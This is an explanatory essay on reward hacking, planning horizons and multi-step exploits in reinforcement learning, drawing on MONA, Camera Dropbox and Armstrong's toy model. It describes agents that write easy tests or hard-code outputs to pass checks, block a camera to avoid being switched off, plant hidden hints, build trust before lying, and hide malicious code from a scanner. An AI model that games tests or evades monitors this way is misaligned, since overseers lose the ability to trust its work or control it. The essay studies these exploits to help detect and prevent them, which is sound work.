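# Long-horizon planning and multi-step reward exploits

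## Reward hacking, planning horizons and the argument in four premises

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what happens when it acts in some environment and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score, or reward, is usually a stand-in for what the designer wants, and an agent can sometimes get a high score through behaviour that the designer would not want if they understood it. This is called reward hacking, and a particular way of doing it is an exploit. An exploit may take a single action or several actions that raise the score only in combination. According to one argument in AI safety, agents find more of these multi-step exploits when training counts rewards further into the future.

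Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that identifies prime numbers. It first writes ten tests, each pairing a number with an answer, and earns a reward if the answers are correct. It then writes the function and earns a reward for each test the function passes. If the agent picks ten primes and labels them correctly, it earns the same first reward as it would for a mix of primes and non-primes. But a function that answers "yes" to every number now passes all ten tests, when it would have failed some in a mixed set. The easy tests therefore increase only the second reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on a task built on this pattern.

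Ordinary practice is close to this. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes how coding agents now commonly implement a specification, write the tests, choose the expected outputs and report that the work is ready. Sion and April point out that the tests act as a reward once passing them ends the work, and that many more programs pass a handful of tests than meet the specification. In their experiment, though, the agents' programs were correct and only their tests were incomplete. A separate checker starting from a fresh context caught more of the 46 planted faults than the agents' tests did.

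Reward hacking comes from the gap between what a designer intends and what the reward measures. The gap is small in chess, where winning is clearly defined. It is wider in a video game such as StarCraft, where people tacitly assume a limit on a player's actions per minute, and wider still in open conversation. A chatbot rewarded by human ratings may learn to agree with whatever the user believes, which takes one reply and no preparation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that hard-code expected test outputs, copy a reference solution, or call a search tool and then guess the answer anyway. "Specification gaming" is a broader term for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits of a reward or a measuring mechanism.

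### Terms from reinforcement learning

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. A step is one action, and it ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment. A step might be a turn of dialogue, a tool call, or a fraction of a second in a video game. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt.

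Training needs a single number for how well things went from a given step onwards. That number is the return, the sum of the rewards from step *t* to the end of the episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. The value of a situation is the expected return from following a policy from there on. The formula can be rewritten as Gₜ = rₜ + γ·Gₜ₊₁, so the return at each step includes the discounted return at the next one. This is how a reward at the end of an episode counts toward the return from actions at its beginning.

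Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with numbers. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. When γ is 0, the agent is myopic, and only the immediate reward counts. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step. The expected length of the interaction is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, which gives the usual rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent looks: about 10 steps when γ is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

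Under the rule, rewards lose weight gradually, with no sharp cutoff. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) is roughly right that γ sets an effective horizon and that rewards far beyond it hardly count. A designer who wants a sharp cutoff can have training add up only the next few rewards.

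Here, ordinary reinforcement learning means training on the return of the whole episode. If the episode's length is known, the discount factor γ can be 1. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example in which the agent acts over many turns and receives only one reward, when the interaction ends. Training maximizes the expected value of that reward, so it reinforces or discourages every action, including the first, based on the final result.

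### Four things called a horizon

Writers use "long-horizon" for at least four quantities. The first is the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps of future reward that the training process counts when it evaluates an action. The second is the length of the episode. The third is how far ahead the trained policy plans while acting. The fourth is the length of the task, measured in steps, tokens, lines of code or hours of human work. These quantities are easy to confuse because they often increase together, but one can increase without the others.

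Episodes can be much longer than the optimisation horizon. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for a team video game whose matches can run to tens of thousands of steps. Its discount factor of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of roughly 1,400 steps, or about three minutes of play. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast code for graphics processors. The model had four attempts per episode and saw how each one ran before making the next. They used a discount factor of 0.4, which by the rule of thumb gives a horizon of 1.7 attempts.

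A designer's choice of episode also does not determine how far ahead training pushes an agent to care about results. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates the "intuitive episode", the natural-looking unit a designer picks, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pushes the agent to care about results. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which each day is nominally a separate episode, and an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. A standard policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens whatever earned more within the episode, learned to take the point. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although the method was set to ignore all later episodes. This is probably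 because an agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with a gift, which raises its estimate of what giving is worth.

The policy's own planning can also reach past the optimisation horizon. A language model trained to predict the next word still writes coherent paragraphs, partly because it learned from text by people who plan. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah make this point in a blog post on their paper, also titled *MONA*, and warn that "plan" is a slippery word. But there is evidence that models do more than imitate. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on path-finding puzzles by next-word prediction carried information about words well ahead of the one they were about to produce. *Scheming AIs* notes that next-word training can favour computation at one word that helps with later words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025)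 cites work that found good moves up to three half-moves ahead represented inside a chess-playing network.

A policy may also learn aims that extend beyond the period training rewards, so myopic optimisation does not guarantee a myopic policy. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent rewarded in training for the gold coins it gathers within ten minutes. The agent could learn to maximise gold coins for all time, because this aim may earn the same reward within the ten minutes as the aim of maximising coins only for that period.

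The remaining meaning of "horizon", task length, is the loosest. A ten-hour programming job might be split into two hundred steps, with a checker that scores each step as it happens. If training credits each action only with its own score, the optimisation horizon is one step, however long the job, but it is the whole job if training adds up the scores from each step to the end. Step-by-step rewards therefore allow a short optimisation horizon but don't guarantee one. Several groups are building such rewards for practical reasons. *Tev* (2026) reports that agents can work alone for hours to days, while the available training tasks are mostly short. It proposes frequent rewards for progress because a single reward at the end of a long task gives agents too little to learn from. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a project that scores the intermediate steps of software-engineering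 agents against written criteria.

Benchmarks of "long-horizon" coding usually use the term to mean task length. *SpecBench* (2026), for example, measures it by the lines of code in a reference solution. Line count reflects how much there is to build, not how far ahead the model was trained to optimize reward.

### The argument

With the terms in place, the case for expecting more exploits from longer horizons runs as follows.

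1. Some exploits need a setup step that earns nothing by itself.
2. An optimiser whose horizon ends before the payoff step has no reason to choose the setup step.
3. Training over long episodes can find such sequences and reinforce them.
4. Lengthening the horizon opens more exploits than it closes.

Therefore agents trained over longer horizons will show more exploits, and subtler ones.

"Horizon" here means the optimisation horizon. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. A multi-step exploit is, roughly, one that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own, and the prime-number tests show that such exploits can exist. "Earns nothing" has to mean "earns nothing extra", because the agent is rewarded for its ten correct tests, but no more for easy tests than for thorough ones. How common these exploits are among the ones agents actually attempt is an empirical question. *SWE-Marathon*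 (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, recorded several exploit attempts that ran to 30 or 40 steps or more. None of its trials produced an exploit that earned reward, and a long attempt may contain many unnecessary steps.

Premise 2 follows almost directly from the formula for the return. If the payoff has a weight of zero, the easy tests and the thorough tests score the same, so training has no basis for favouring the easy ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent trained on one step at a time. Such an agent has an incentive to influence its present situation and reward but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to influence everything up to the end of the episode. The same limit affects honest work. When Baronio and colleagues tried crediting each attempt with its own score alone, training failed to reward weak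 early drafts that led to fast code later. Because the premise is about the optimiser and policies can themselves plan, predicting what a trained policy will do takes a further assumption.

Whether training finds these sequences is an empirical question, and premise 3 combines two conditions. The agent has to try the setup and the payoff in the same episode at least occasionally (exploration), and the training process has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for the late reward (credit assignment). Neither looks difficult in a two-step task, but both might be over hundreds of steps, and the shortage of signal that *Tev* describes for honest long tasks could also make exploits hard to learn. On the other hand, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* stresses that a reward that depends only on the final state leaves all the steps in between unconstrained.

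Premise 4 is also empirical, and it is the hardest of the four to test because it is a claim about a balance. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example that shows both sides of that balance. An agent at a fork can take the right-hand branch, which gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is 0 when γ is 0, rises to 12.5 when γ is 0.5, and falls back to 0 when γ is 1. The best policy takes the right-hand branch for middling values of γ and the left-hand branch for very small and very large values. If the 50 were the reward from an exploit and the −50 the penalty for being found out, a somewhat longer horizon would make the exploit the best policy, but a much longer one would not. Farquhar and colleagues treat the link between horizon and exploits as a general rule that is "not strictly true" but "heuristically right".

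The four premises don't quite support the conclusion's further claim that the exploits will be subtler. That claim also requires that exploits spread over several steps be harder to see. Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons for this: there are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no human evaluator has met before. The second reason already applies in the prime-number case, where someone who checked the ten tests one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them.

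## What counts as a multi-step exploit

Farquhar and colleagues call an exploit multi-step when its high return depends on at least two steps of an undesired strategy that are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient". An agent using that exploit must take all of these steps to get the return, though a different exploit might earn the same return.

This is slightly broader than the argument's first premise, in which the setup step earns no extra reward. A setup step may also earn some reward itself, and then a short-sighted agent can come across the exploit without planning far enough ahead to foresee the payoff. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as finding the setup "by accident" and think it much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation towards an exploit.

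### The removal test

The definition suggests testing for a multi-step exploit by changing one step, keeping the rest, and checking whether the gain disappears. In the prime-number example, the function that always answers "yes" would fail some tests if the set were mixed. Changing the function instead is less clear-cut, because a correct function would pass the ten easy tests too. An agent that can reliably write a correct function therefore gains nothing from making the tests easy, unless the reward also favours short code. The tester has to choose a replacement for each step, and the natural choice is whatever the agent would have done without the exploit.

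Suppose the gain is *g* when both steps are present and 0 when either is missing. If the tester scores each step by how much gain is lost when it is removed, both steps get *g*, for a total of 2*g*. If the tester scores each step by adding it alone to an honest run, both get 0. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this problem for agent failures that need two wrong steps, and divides the credit using the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Each step then gets *g*/2. In a simulated agent whose failure needed two particular steps, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about 0.

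The tester also has to decide what happens after the changed step. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, re-executes everything that follows, and checks whether the run now succeeds. The alternative is to keep the later steps unchanged. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that the two methods can give different results. In a small constructed example, redoing a retrieval step lowered the expected outcome by 0.50 when later steps could respond to the change and by 0.25 when they could not, because half of the step's effect came from its influence on what the agent did next.

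Asking the agent to redo a step can fail to show how much the step mattered. Mahale points out that if a policy makes the same choice every time, redoing the step changes nothing, so the measured effect is zero even if the step was decisive. This is a problem for exploits that training has reinforced, because an agent that always writes easy tests will write easy tests again. The tester has to force a different action or give the step to another model.

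In a loan task designed by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. It can increase its reward by hinting at the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model that had not gone through the training and had it make the decisions instead. Early in training, the agent did only slightly better than the frozen model, so the exploit lay mostly in the summary. The gap widened later, which they interpret as the agent learning to read its own hints. But agents that learned no exploit showed a similar gap, about half of their reward, because they had become better at loan decisions. The swap therefore shows that the second step matters, but other evidence is needed to show that the strategy is undesired.

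Blocking a step to see whether it caused the gain can also mislead when the agent has a backup plan. Suppose an agent rewrites a test file, but would have hard-coded the answers if the file had been locked. If the tester blocks the rewrite and lets the agent carry on, the gain survives, even though the rewrite produced it in the actual run. Philosophers call this preemption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation treated preemption led him to revise it fairly radically. In the test-file case, if the tester holds the later steps fixed, blocking the rewrite removes the gain, which correctly identifies the rewrite as the cause.

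### Hard cases

Suppose an agent finds a way to claim one undeserved point and does so a thousand times. This is a repeated single-step exploit, because removing one claim would lower the total by one point without affecting the other 999. It would be a multi-step exploit if the only reward were a bonus for reaching 1,000 points, because no claim would earn any reward without the others.

A long search that ends in one decisive cheat is harder to classify. *SWE-Marathon* lists openings that the verifiers of very long programming tasks can leave, such as build hooks (scripts that run automatically while a program compiles) and compiler tools that the agent can overwrite. An agent might read forty files before it finds one of these openings and uses it once. If the tester deletes the reading and lets the agent continue, the agent no longer knows about the opening and doesn't cheat, but if the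 tester keeps the cheat while deleting the reading, the gain remains.

Comparing many episodes settles most such cases. If the opening is always in the same place, a trained agent could go straight to it, so the exploit is single-step and the search was only how the agent found it. If the agent needs something that changes every time, such as a new password, no fixed action would work, so the search is a setup step. The loan exploit is like the password case because nationality varies between applicants.

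Whether an exploit is multi-step can depend on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues class hard-coding expected outputs in one submission as single-step, and give it as an example of what their training method cannot prevent. But an agent must first get those outputs. In *SpecBench*, an agent whose task was to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This exploit is single-step if the whole submission is one step, but multi-step if each command is a step, because the lookup program was useless without the saved results.

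The most common failure in *SpecBench* needs no setup. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping records, and each part passed its own tests. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combine these features in a single query. Building it took many steps, but it is not a multi-step exploit, because each part earned its own share of the score and none made another part's tests easier to pass. *SpecBench* counts the shortfall as reward hacking, although it describes the behaviour as not deliberate. That label is defensible because reward hacking doesn't require intent.

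A lie that works only if the victim trusts the agent is part of a multi-step exploit if the agent built that trust in order to use it, because the earlier reliable service set up the betrayal. If the victim trusted the agent from the start, the lie is a single-step exploit. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who become credible by providing accurate information or useful services, and describes when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied the initial trust of a simulated customer. Across 18 models that had no instruction to lie, the rate of lying stayed around 24–25% at all three trust levels, but trust had a much larger effect on whether the lies succeeded.

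A delayed reward is not enough to make an exploit multi-step. An agent can tell one lie and be rewarded a week later, when the victim acts on it. An optimiser with a short horizon would miss that reward, but only one of the agent's actions produced it.

A plan is not enough to make behavior a multi-step exploit either, because the same kind of plan can come with a gain or without one. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had models play repeated games in which they wrote private plans and made commitments. In a game about ordering dinner, GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials, and over 90% of those breaches were already in its private plans. But its agents all ordered the expensive meal every round and earned 2.00 each, the same payoff they would get if everyone just ordered for themselves. They would probably have earned as much without the false promises. Agents based on Llama broke their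 commitments about as often but averaged 2.99.

### Where one step ends

These verdicts depend on what counts as a step. *CPGD* (2025) describes two conventions for training language models. Either each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, or the whole response is one action that ends the episode. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that when a complete response is the action, a one-turn task has one step, while a conversation still has several. Individual tokens usually don't count as steps in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because the environment returns nothing between them.

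Now suppose the agent submits its prime-number tests and its function in a single message and gets one score for both. The easy tests, the useless function and the harm to the user are the same as before, but the exploit is now single-step. Even an optimiser with a horizon of one step would reinforce it, because one reward covers both the setup and the payoff.

The method from Farquhar and colleagues removes the incentive to prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in a later one, but the evaluator still has to catch any exploit that fits inside one step. They therefore tell designers to make a step no larger than the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. Making steps smaller doesn't remove the incentive by itself, because under ordinary reinforcement learning the late reward still counts towards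 every earlier step.

### What the setup changes

Multi-step exploits differ in what the setup step alters, and so in where an overseer would have to look for it.

| What the setup changes | Setup step | Payoff step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verifier | Write ten easy tests | Submit a function that passes only easy tests |
| A sensor | Push a box in front of a camera | Collect a reward that the camera would have prevented |
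| Information carried to a later step | Hint at nationality through the tone of a loan summary | Decide the loan using the hint |
| Another party's beliefs | Give reliable service until the other party trusts the agent | Tell a lie that the other party now believes |
| The agent's access or resources | Create email accounts | Use them to send ransomware |

The verifier, sensor and loan examples come from experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. The ransomware example is a scenario they imagine for an agent trained to make money using a computer. The categories overlap. For example, an agent that forges a log file changes both a sensor's record and the beliefs of whoever reads it.

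*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently, into cases where the reward signal itself is flawed and cases where the reward is reasonable but bugs and missing constraints in the environment let the agent bypass the task. Fixing the first kind requires a new reward, and fixing the second requires repairs to the environment, although the paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, one could blame the easy tests on a reward that ignores how much the tests cover or on an environment that lets the agent write its own tests, and the overseer should watch the tests in either case.

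### Are multi-step exploits harder to detect?

An overseer who checks steps one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, though the transcripts from Farquhar and colleagues' experiments support this only partly. In one task, the function had to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. Partway through training, an agent that would later learn the exploit wrote ten tests, none with more than one word. Most were correct, and a reader could easily miss how narrow they were. Later in training, such agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, which is easy to notice. The exploit stayed much less conspicuous in the loan summaries, where a negative hint could be as mild as a remark that the applicant's credit history was missing.

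If a setup step alters the verifier or a sensor, the overseer judges later steps with a faulty instrument. Training can also teach an agent to hide its steps. In the ransomware scenario, a scanner on outgoing code would probably catch the attack at first. If the agent loses reward whenever the scanner catches it, ordinary reinforcement learning might teach it to compress the malicious code so the scanner misses it.

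Long sequences can also lead to situations the overseer has never seen. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In Go, the reward measures exactly what the designers want, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is a discovery or an exploit.

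The objection is that more steps leave more traces. If each of ten necessary steps had an independent 10% chance of looking suspicious, an overseer would notice at least one about 65% of the time. But if each step is harmless on its own, the chance per step is close to zero, and extra steps barely increase the overseer's chance of noticing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether individual steps look suspicious.

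*LH-Deception* (2025) offers some support for the objection. In simulated long interactions, models that deceived more ended up less trusted by their supervisor. DeepSeek V3-0324, with a deception rate of about 0.8, ended with a trust score below −0.75. But repeated deception gives a supervisor far more to notice than one carefully prepared cheat does.

Evidence of an exploit may also lie outside the record that the overseer reads. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task descriptions, trajectories and outcomes of 40 agent runs, and asked which involved reward hacking. The model was right only 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and a majority vote over three attempts missed 65% of the actual cases. This shows that a full trajectory can be poor evidence. It records what the agent attempted, but an overseer may also need the grader's source code and a record of how the score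 was computed to tell whether the attempt affected the reward. For exploits that tamper with the verifier, logging every change to the verifier may help more than reading more of the trajectory. The experiment didn't compare short exploits with long ones, so it doesn't show whether extra steps make an exploit harder to detect.

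## Why a short planning horizon hides an exploit

According to Premise 2, an optimiser whose horizon ends before the payoff step has no reason to choose the setup step. How strictly this is true depends on the kind of horizon. In an invented example, an agent can earn reward by two routes. The honest route earns 1 at step 4 and ends the episode. The exploit earns 1 at step 9 and another 1 at step 14.

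Suppose training uses a discount factor. Seen from the first step, the honest reward has weight γ³, and the two rewards from the exploit have weights γ⁸ and γ¹³. Dividing everything by γ³, the exploit has the higher return when

γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ > 1

The exploit is worth more than the honest route when γ is above about 0.908. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.94 times as much, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth 1.86 times as much. By the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), the threshold corresponds to a horizon of about 11 steps, although the last payoff is 14 steps away.

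Suppose training instead adds up rewards at full weight over a fixed number of steps and ignores everything later. With a horizon of 4 to 8 steps, only the honest reward is in range. From 9 to 13 steps, the two routes tie at 1 each, and any small penalty per step makes the shorter, honest route score higher. The exploit earns more only when the horizon reaches step 14.

The difference between a discounted horizon and a hard cut-off grows with the size of the payoff. If the reward at step 14 were 10 instead of 1, a discounting optimiser would choose the exploit at any γ above about 0.77, a horizon of just over four steps by the rule of thumb. An optimiser with a hard cut-off at 13 steps would ignore that reward, however large it was. Farquhar and colleagues give this guarantee as the advantage of a hard cut-off. With discounting, a large enough reward can outweigh any delay unless γ is 0,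 so premise 2 is only approximately true.

### Armstrong's toy model

The most direct test of the premise began as a thought experiment. In *A toy model of the control problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) imagined a robot that pushes blocks around a grid. Its programmers want one block in a hole and offer a reward of 1 for it, but because the environment is noisy, one block earns the reward only with probability 0.99. A second block raises the probability to 0.9999, and six blocks bring it within a trillionth of 1. To stop the robot after the first block, a second program monitors the bottom row through a camera and switches the robot off when a block appears in the hole. A robot that plans around the camera can cover its view with one block, push the others into the hole unseen, and then push in the block that covered the camera.

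The five extra blocks together add less than 0.01 to the robot's expected reward, so the exploit is worthwhile only if the penalty for each step is far smaller than that. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a browser demo, implemented the idea on a 5-by-7 grid with six blocks. One person who tried a live demo of the model recalled that, under its rules, the optimal move was to do exactly what the humans wanted.

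Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, small enough for a computer to list the value of every action in every situation. The program fills in this table in repeated passes. Each pass carries information about rewards back by one more step, so the number of passes measures how far ahead the robot looks. *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* describes how its behaviour changes with the number of passes:

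| Passes | What the robot does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself efficiently, to avoid losing too much reward |
| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, after which the camera turns it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes two boxes in |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes all the boxes in, by the most efficient route |
| 45 | Has correct values for every starting position |

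The exploit needs 17 passes, nearly three times the 6 needed for the intended behaviour. The reward and the rules are the same at both depths, so only the extra foresight can explain the change. The behaviour at 3 passes is also unwanted. The reward for a box is out of range at that depth but the losses are not, so the robot does best by ending the episode quickly. A slightly longer horizon removes this behaviour.

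### Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues turned Armstrong's idea into an experiment called Camera Dropbox. In the main version, the grid has four rows and four columns, with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want exactly one box in the hole. The exploit is to block the camera's view with a box and then get both boxes into the hole.

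Unlike Armstrong's original numbers, these make the exploit clearly worthwhile. Even 50 steps reduce the total reward by only 0.5, so the second box always adds more reward than the extra steps take away if the agent can get it in before the episode ends. Whether training favours the exploit then depends on whether the second box falls within the horizon.

To control the horizon exactly, the researchers used value iteration, the same kind of repeated pass that Armstrong used. Every situation starts with a value of 0. On each pass, the program updates the value of every situation as follows:

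new value = the highest, over all actions, of (reward now + old value of the next situation)

After one pass, a situation's value reflects the best reward available in a single step. After two passes, it reflects the best total over two steps, because the old value contains the result of the first pass. Stopping after *M* passes therefore gives an agent with a hard cut-off at *M* steps. In the invented example above, the honest reward would reach the starting position on pass 4, and the last payoff from the exploit would reach it on pass 14. The researchers varied *M* from 1 (fully myopic) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning).

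Value iteration considers every action in every situation, and here it uses the true rules of the grid, so the agent doesn't have to find the exploit by chance or work out which action earned a late reward. The experiment therefore tests premise 2 in isolation and provides no evidence about premise 3, which concerns whether training can find such sequences.

With a short planning horizon, the agent fails to get any box into the hole because the reward for doing so lies beyond that horizon. With a longer horizon, it pushes in one box, as intended. With an even longer one, it blocks the camera and pushes in two. The changes are gradual because the researchers count how often each behaviour occurs across many starting positions, some of which put the boxes closer to where the agent needs them.

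In the main runs, the agent also received an approval reward, a forecast of how useful each action would be. The researchers calculated the forecast from a policy that pushes in one box and stops. When it was accurate, even a one-step agent behaved as intended, because the forecast supplied the foresight that its training lacked. The exploit appeared only at longer horizons. The researchers then added random noise to the forecast, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, almost the value of a box. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought it closer to the range where the exploit increases its reward. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some horizons without any reward hacking. With no forecast, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the exploit better than with a very noisy forecast.

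If premise 2 is right, a more distant exploit should need a longer horizon. The researchers checked this in a version with four semi-transparent boxes, where blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes the agent needed to block the camera, the longer its horizon could be before it began to use the exploit. Enlarging the grid lengthened the honest route as well, so both behaviours needed a longer horizon. These results are good evidence that the distance to the payoff determines how long a horizon each behaviour needs. They are less helpful to a designer choosing a safe horizon, who usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes.

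The contrast also held for a neural network that had to learn by trial and error. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera, while one-step training with an accurate forecast taught it to push in a single box. The hacking rate under ordinary training was 91.5% in the released data, which Heath (2026) re-examined in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Farquhar and colleagues then started one-step training from a network that already used the exploit every time. The network unlearned the exploit in about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch took.

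That last run shows that a short horizon can help undo an exploit an agent already uses, as well as keep it from discovering one. This network was already using the exploit and collecting the reward for both boxes, but the later reward did not count towards the earlier act of blocking the camera. The accurate forecast was also steering the network towards the intended route, so the run doesn't show that a short horizon alone could undo the habit.

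### The incentive theorem

Camera Dropbox is one small world with one known exploit. Farquhar and colleagues' proof of premise 2 for one-step agents is more general, because it uses only the order of events and which rewards training counts.

The proof starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An action affects the present situation, which affects the present reward and the next situation, and so on to the end of the episode. An agent has a "control incentive" over a part of the diagram if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that part, to a reward that training counts for that action. When an ordinary agent pushes a box in front of the camera, one such path runs through the blocked camera to the reward for the second box. Similar paths run through every later situation and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them.

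The arrows are the same for a one-step agent, and blocking the camera still makes the second reward possible. But training does not count that reward when scoring the push, so the path does not lead to anything the agent is optimising. Its incentive covers only the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval reward. This argument does not depend on the details of cameras or boxes, so it applies equally to exploits that no overseer has thought of or could recognise.

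The theorem doesn't rule out single-step exploits, since the agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is. It also doesn't cover horizons of several steps, where a reward beyond the horizon can influence an action indirectly. Suppose training scores each action by the rewards of five steps, counting the current one. The score for the action at step 1 then excludes a reward at step 8, but the score for the action at step 4 includes it. The reward therefore changes what the agent learns to do at step 4, which can change the rewards it earns by step 5, and those count towards the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues find the overall effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be more benign than optimising for the late reward directly.

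### Lucky setups and uneven returns

Planning one step further ahead does not always bring a higher return, and exploits need not appear in order of length. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between an upper and a lower path, then collects three rewards. A one-step agent takes the upper path and gets a total of 91, the best possible. A two-step agent takes the lower path and gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce this result. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and chooses well by luck, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and chooses badly. An agent that plans over all three steps takes the upper path again. Optimising over the full episode always gives the highest achievable return, but returns at intermediate horizons can rise and fall as the horizon grows.

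The same luck can lead a short-sighted agent into an exploit. Suppose the designer of Camera Dropbox wanted to speed up learning and added a small reward for moving any box to the bottom row, where the hole is. The camera looks along that row, so an agent that collected this reward for both boxes could leave one blocking the camera's view of the other, completing the setup without any foresight. With the invented distances, if the setup takes the first five steps, an agent that has completed it is four steps from the first payoff and then five steps from the second. It can therefore finish the exploit with a horizon of five steps, instead of the fourteen needed from the start.

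This possibility prevents a simple proof that a horizon of *M* steps rules out all exploits longer than *M*. Farquhar and colleagues think it highly unlikely that myopic agents would find long exploits this way in the real world, because undesirable plans that look good over a long period are hard to find without planning. That seems reasonable when setup steps earn nothing, but the argument is weaker when designers add many intermediate rewards, since each one is another chance for a setup step to earn reward immediately.

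In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove that increasing γ adds policies to the set that could be optimal and removes none, which at first seems to conflict with the uneven returns. To define this set, they fix the possible situations, actions and rewards, let the effects of actions vary in every possible way, and include each policy that is optimal in at least one of the resulting worlds. If γ is 0 and there are no ties, the only policy that qualifies is to take the largest immediate reward. With ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies qualify once γ is close enough to 1, unless the highest reward is available everywhere.

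There is no conflict, because the proof changes the world as well as the agent's patience. It takes a world where some policy is best for an impatient agent and slows it down by making each action do nothing some of the time. The same policy is then best for a more patient agent in the slower world, so it stays in the set. If the world stays the same, greater patience can still change which policy is best, as it did in the example with 91 and −91.

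For exploits, this result generalizes premise 2. When γ is 0, a policy that begins with a setup step cannot be optimal in any world if another action gives a higher immediate reward. With a higher γ, such policies can be optimal in some worlds, as can honest plans that need preparation.

### Planning depth and model accuracy

Even with a horizon that reaches the payoff, an agent that plans using a model of the world will find the exploit only if the model is right about how the setup leads to the payoff. In Armstrong's original story, a robot that did not know how the overseer would react would push in its first block and be caught, however far ahead it planned.

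Jiang and colleagues show that planning further ahead with a poor model can make an agent perform worse. They derive an upper limit on how much reward a planner loses when it has to estimate the effects of its actions from data. One part of this limit shrinks as the planner's γ approaches the true discount factor, because the planner then neglects fewer later rewards. The other part comes from errors in the model and grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this second part by at least 100. Because it falls only with the square root of the amount of data, offsetting that increase would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The best γ for planning is therefore often lower than the true discount factor.

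Their experiments support this. In 1,000 randomly generated worlds with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best γ for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the planner got more data. They found the same pattern in a harder problem where the rules were known but the planner could simulate only a limited number of futures. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

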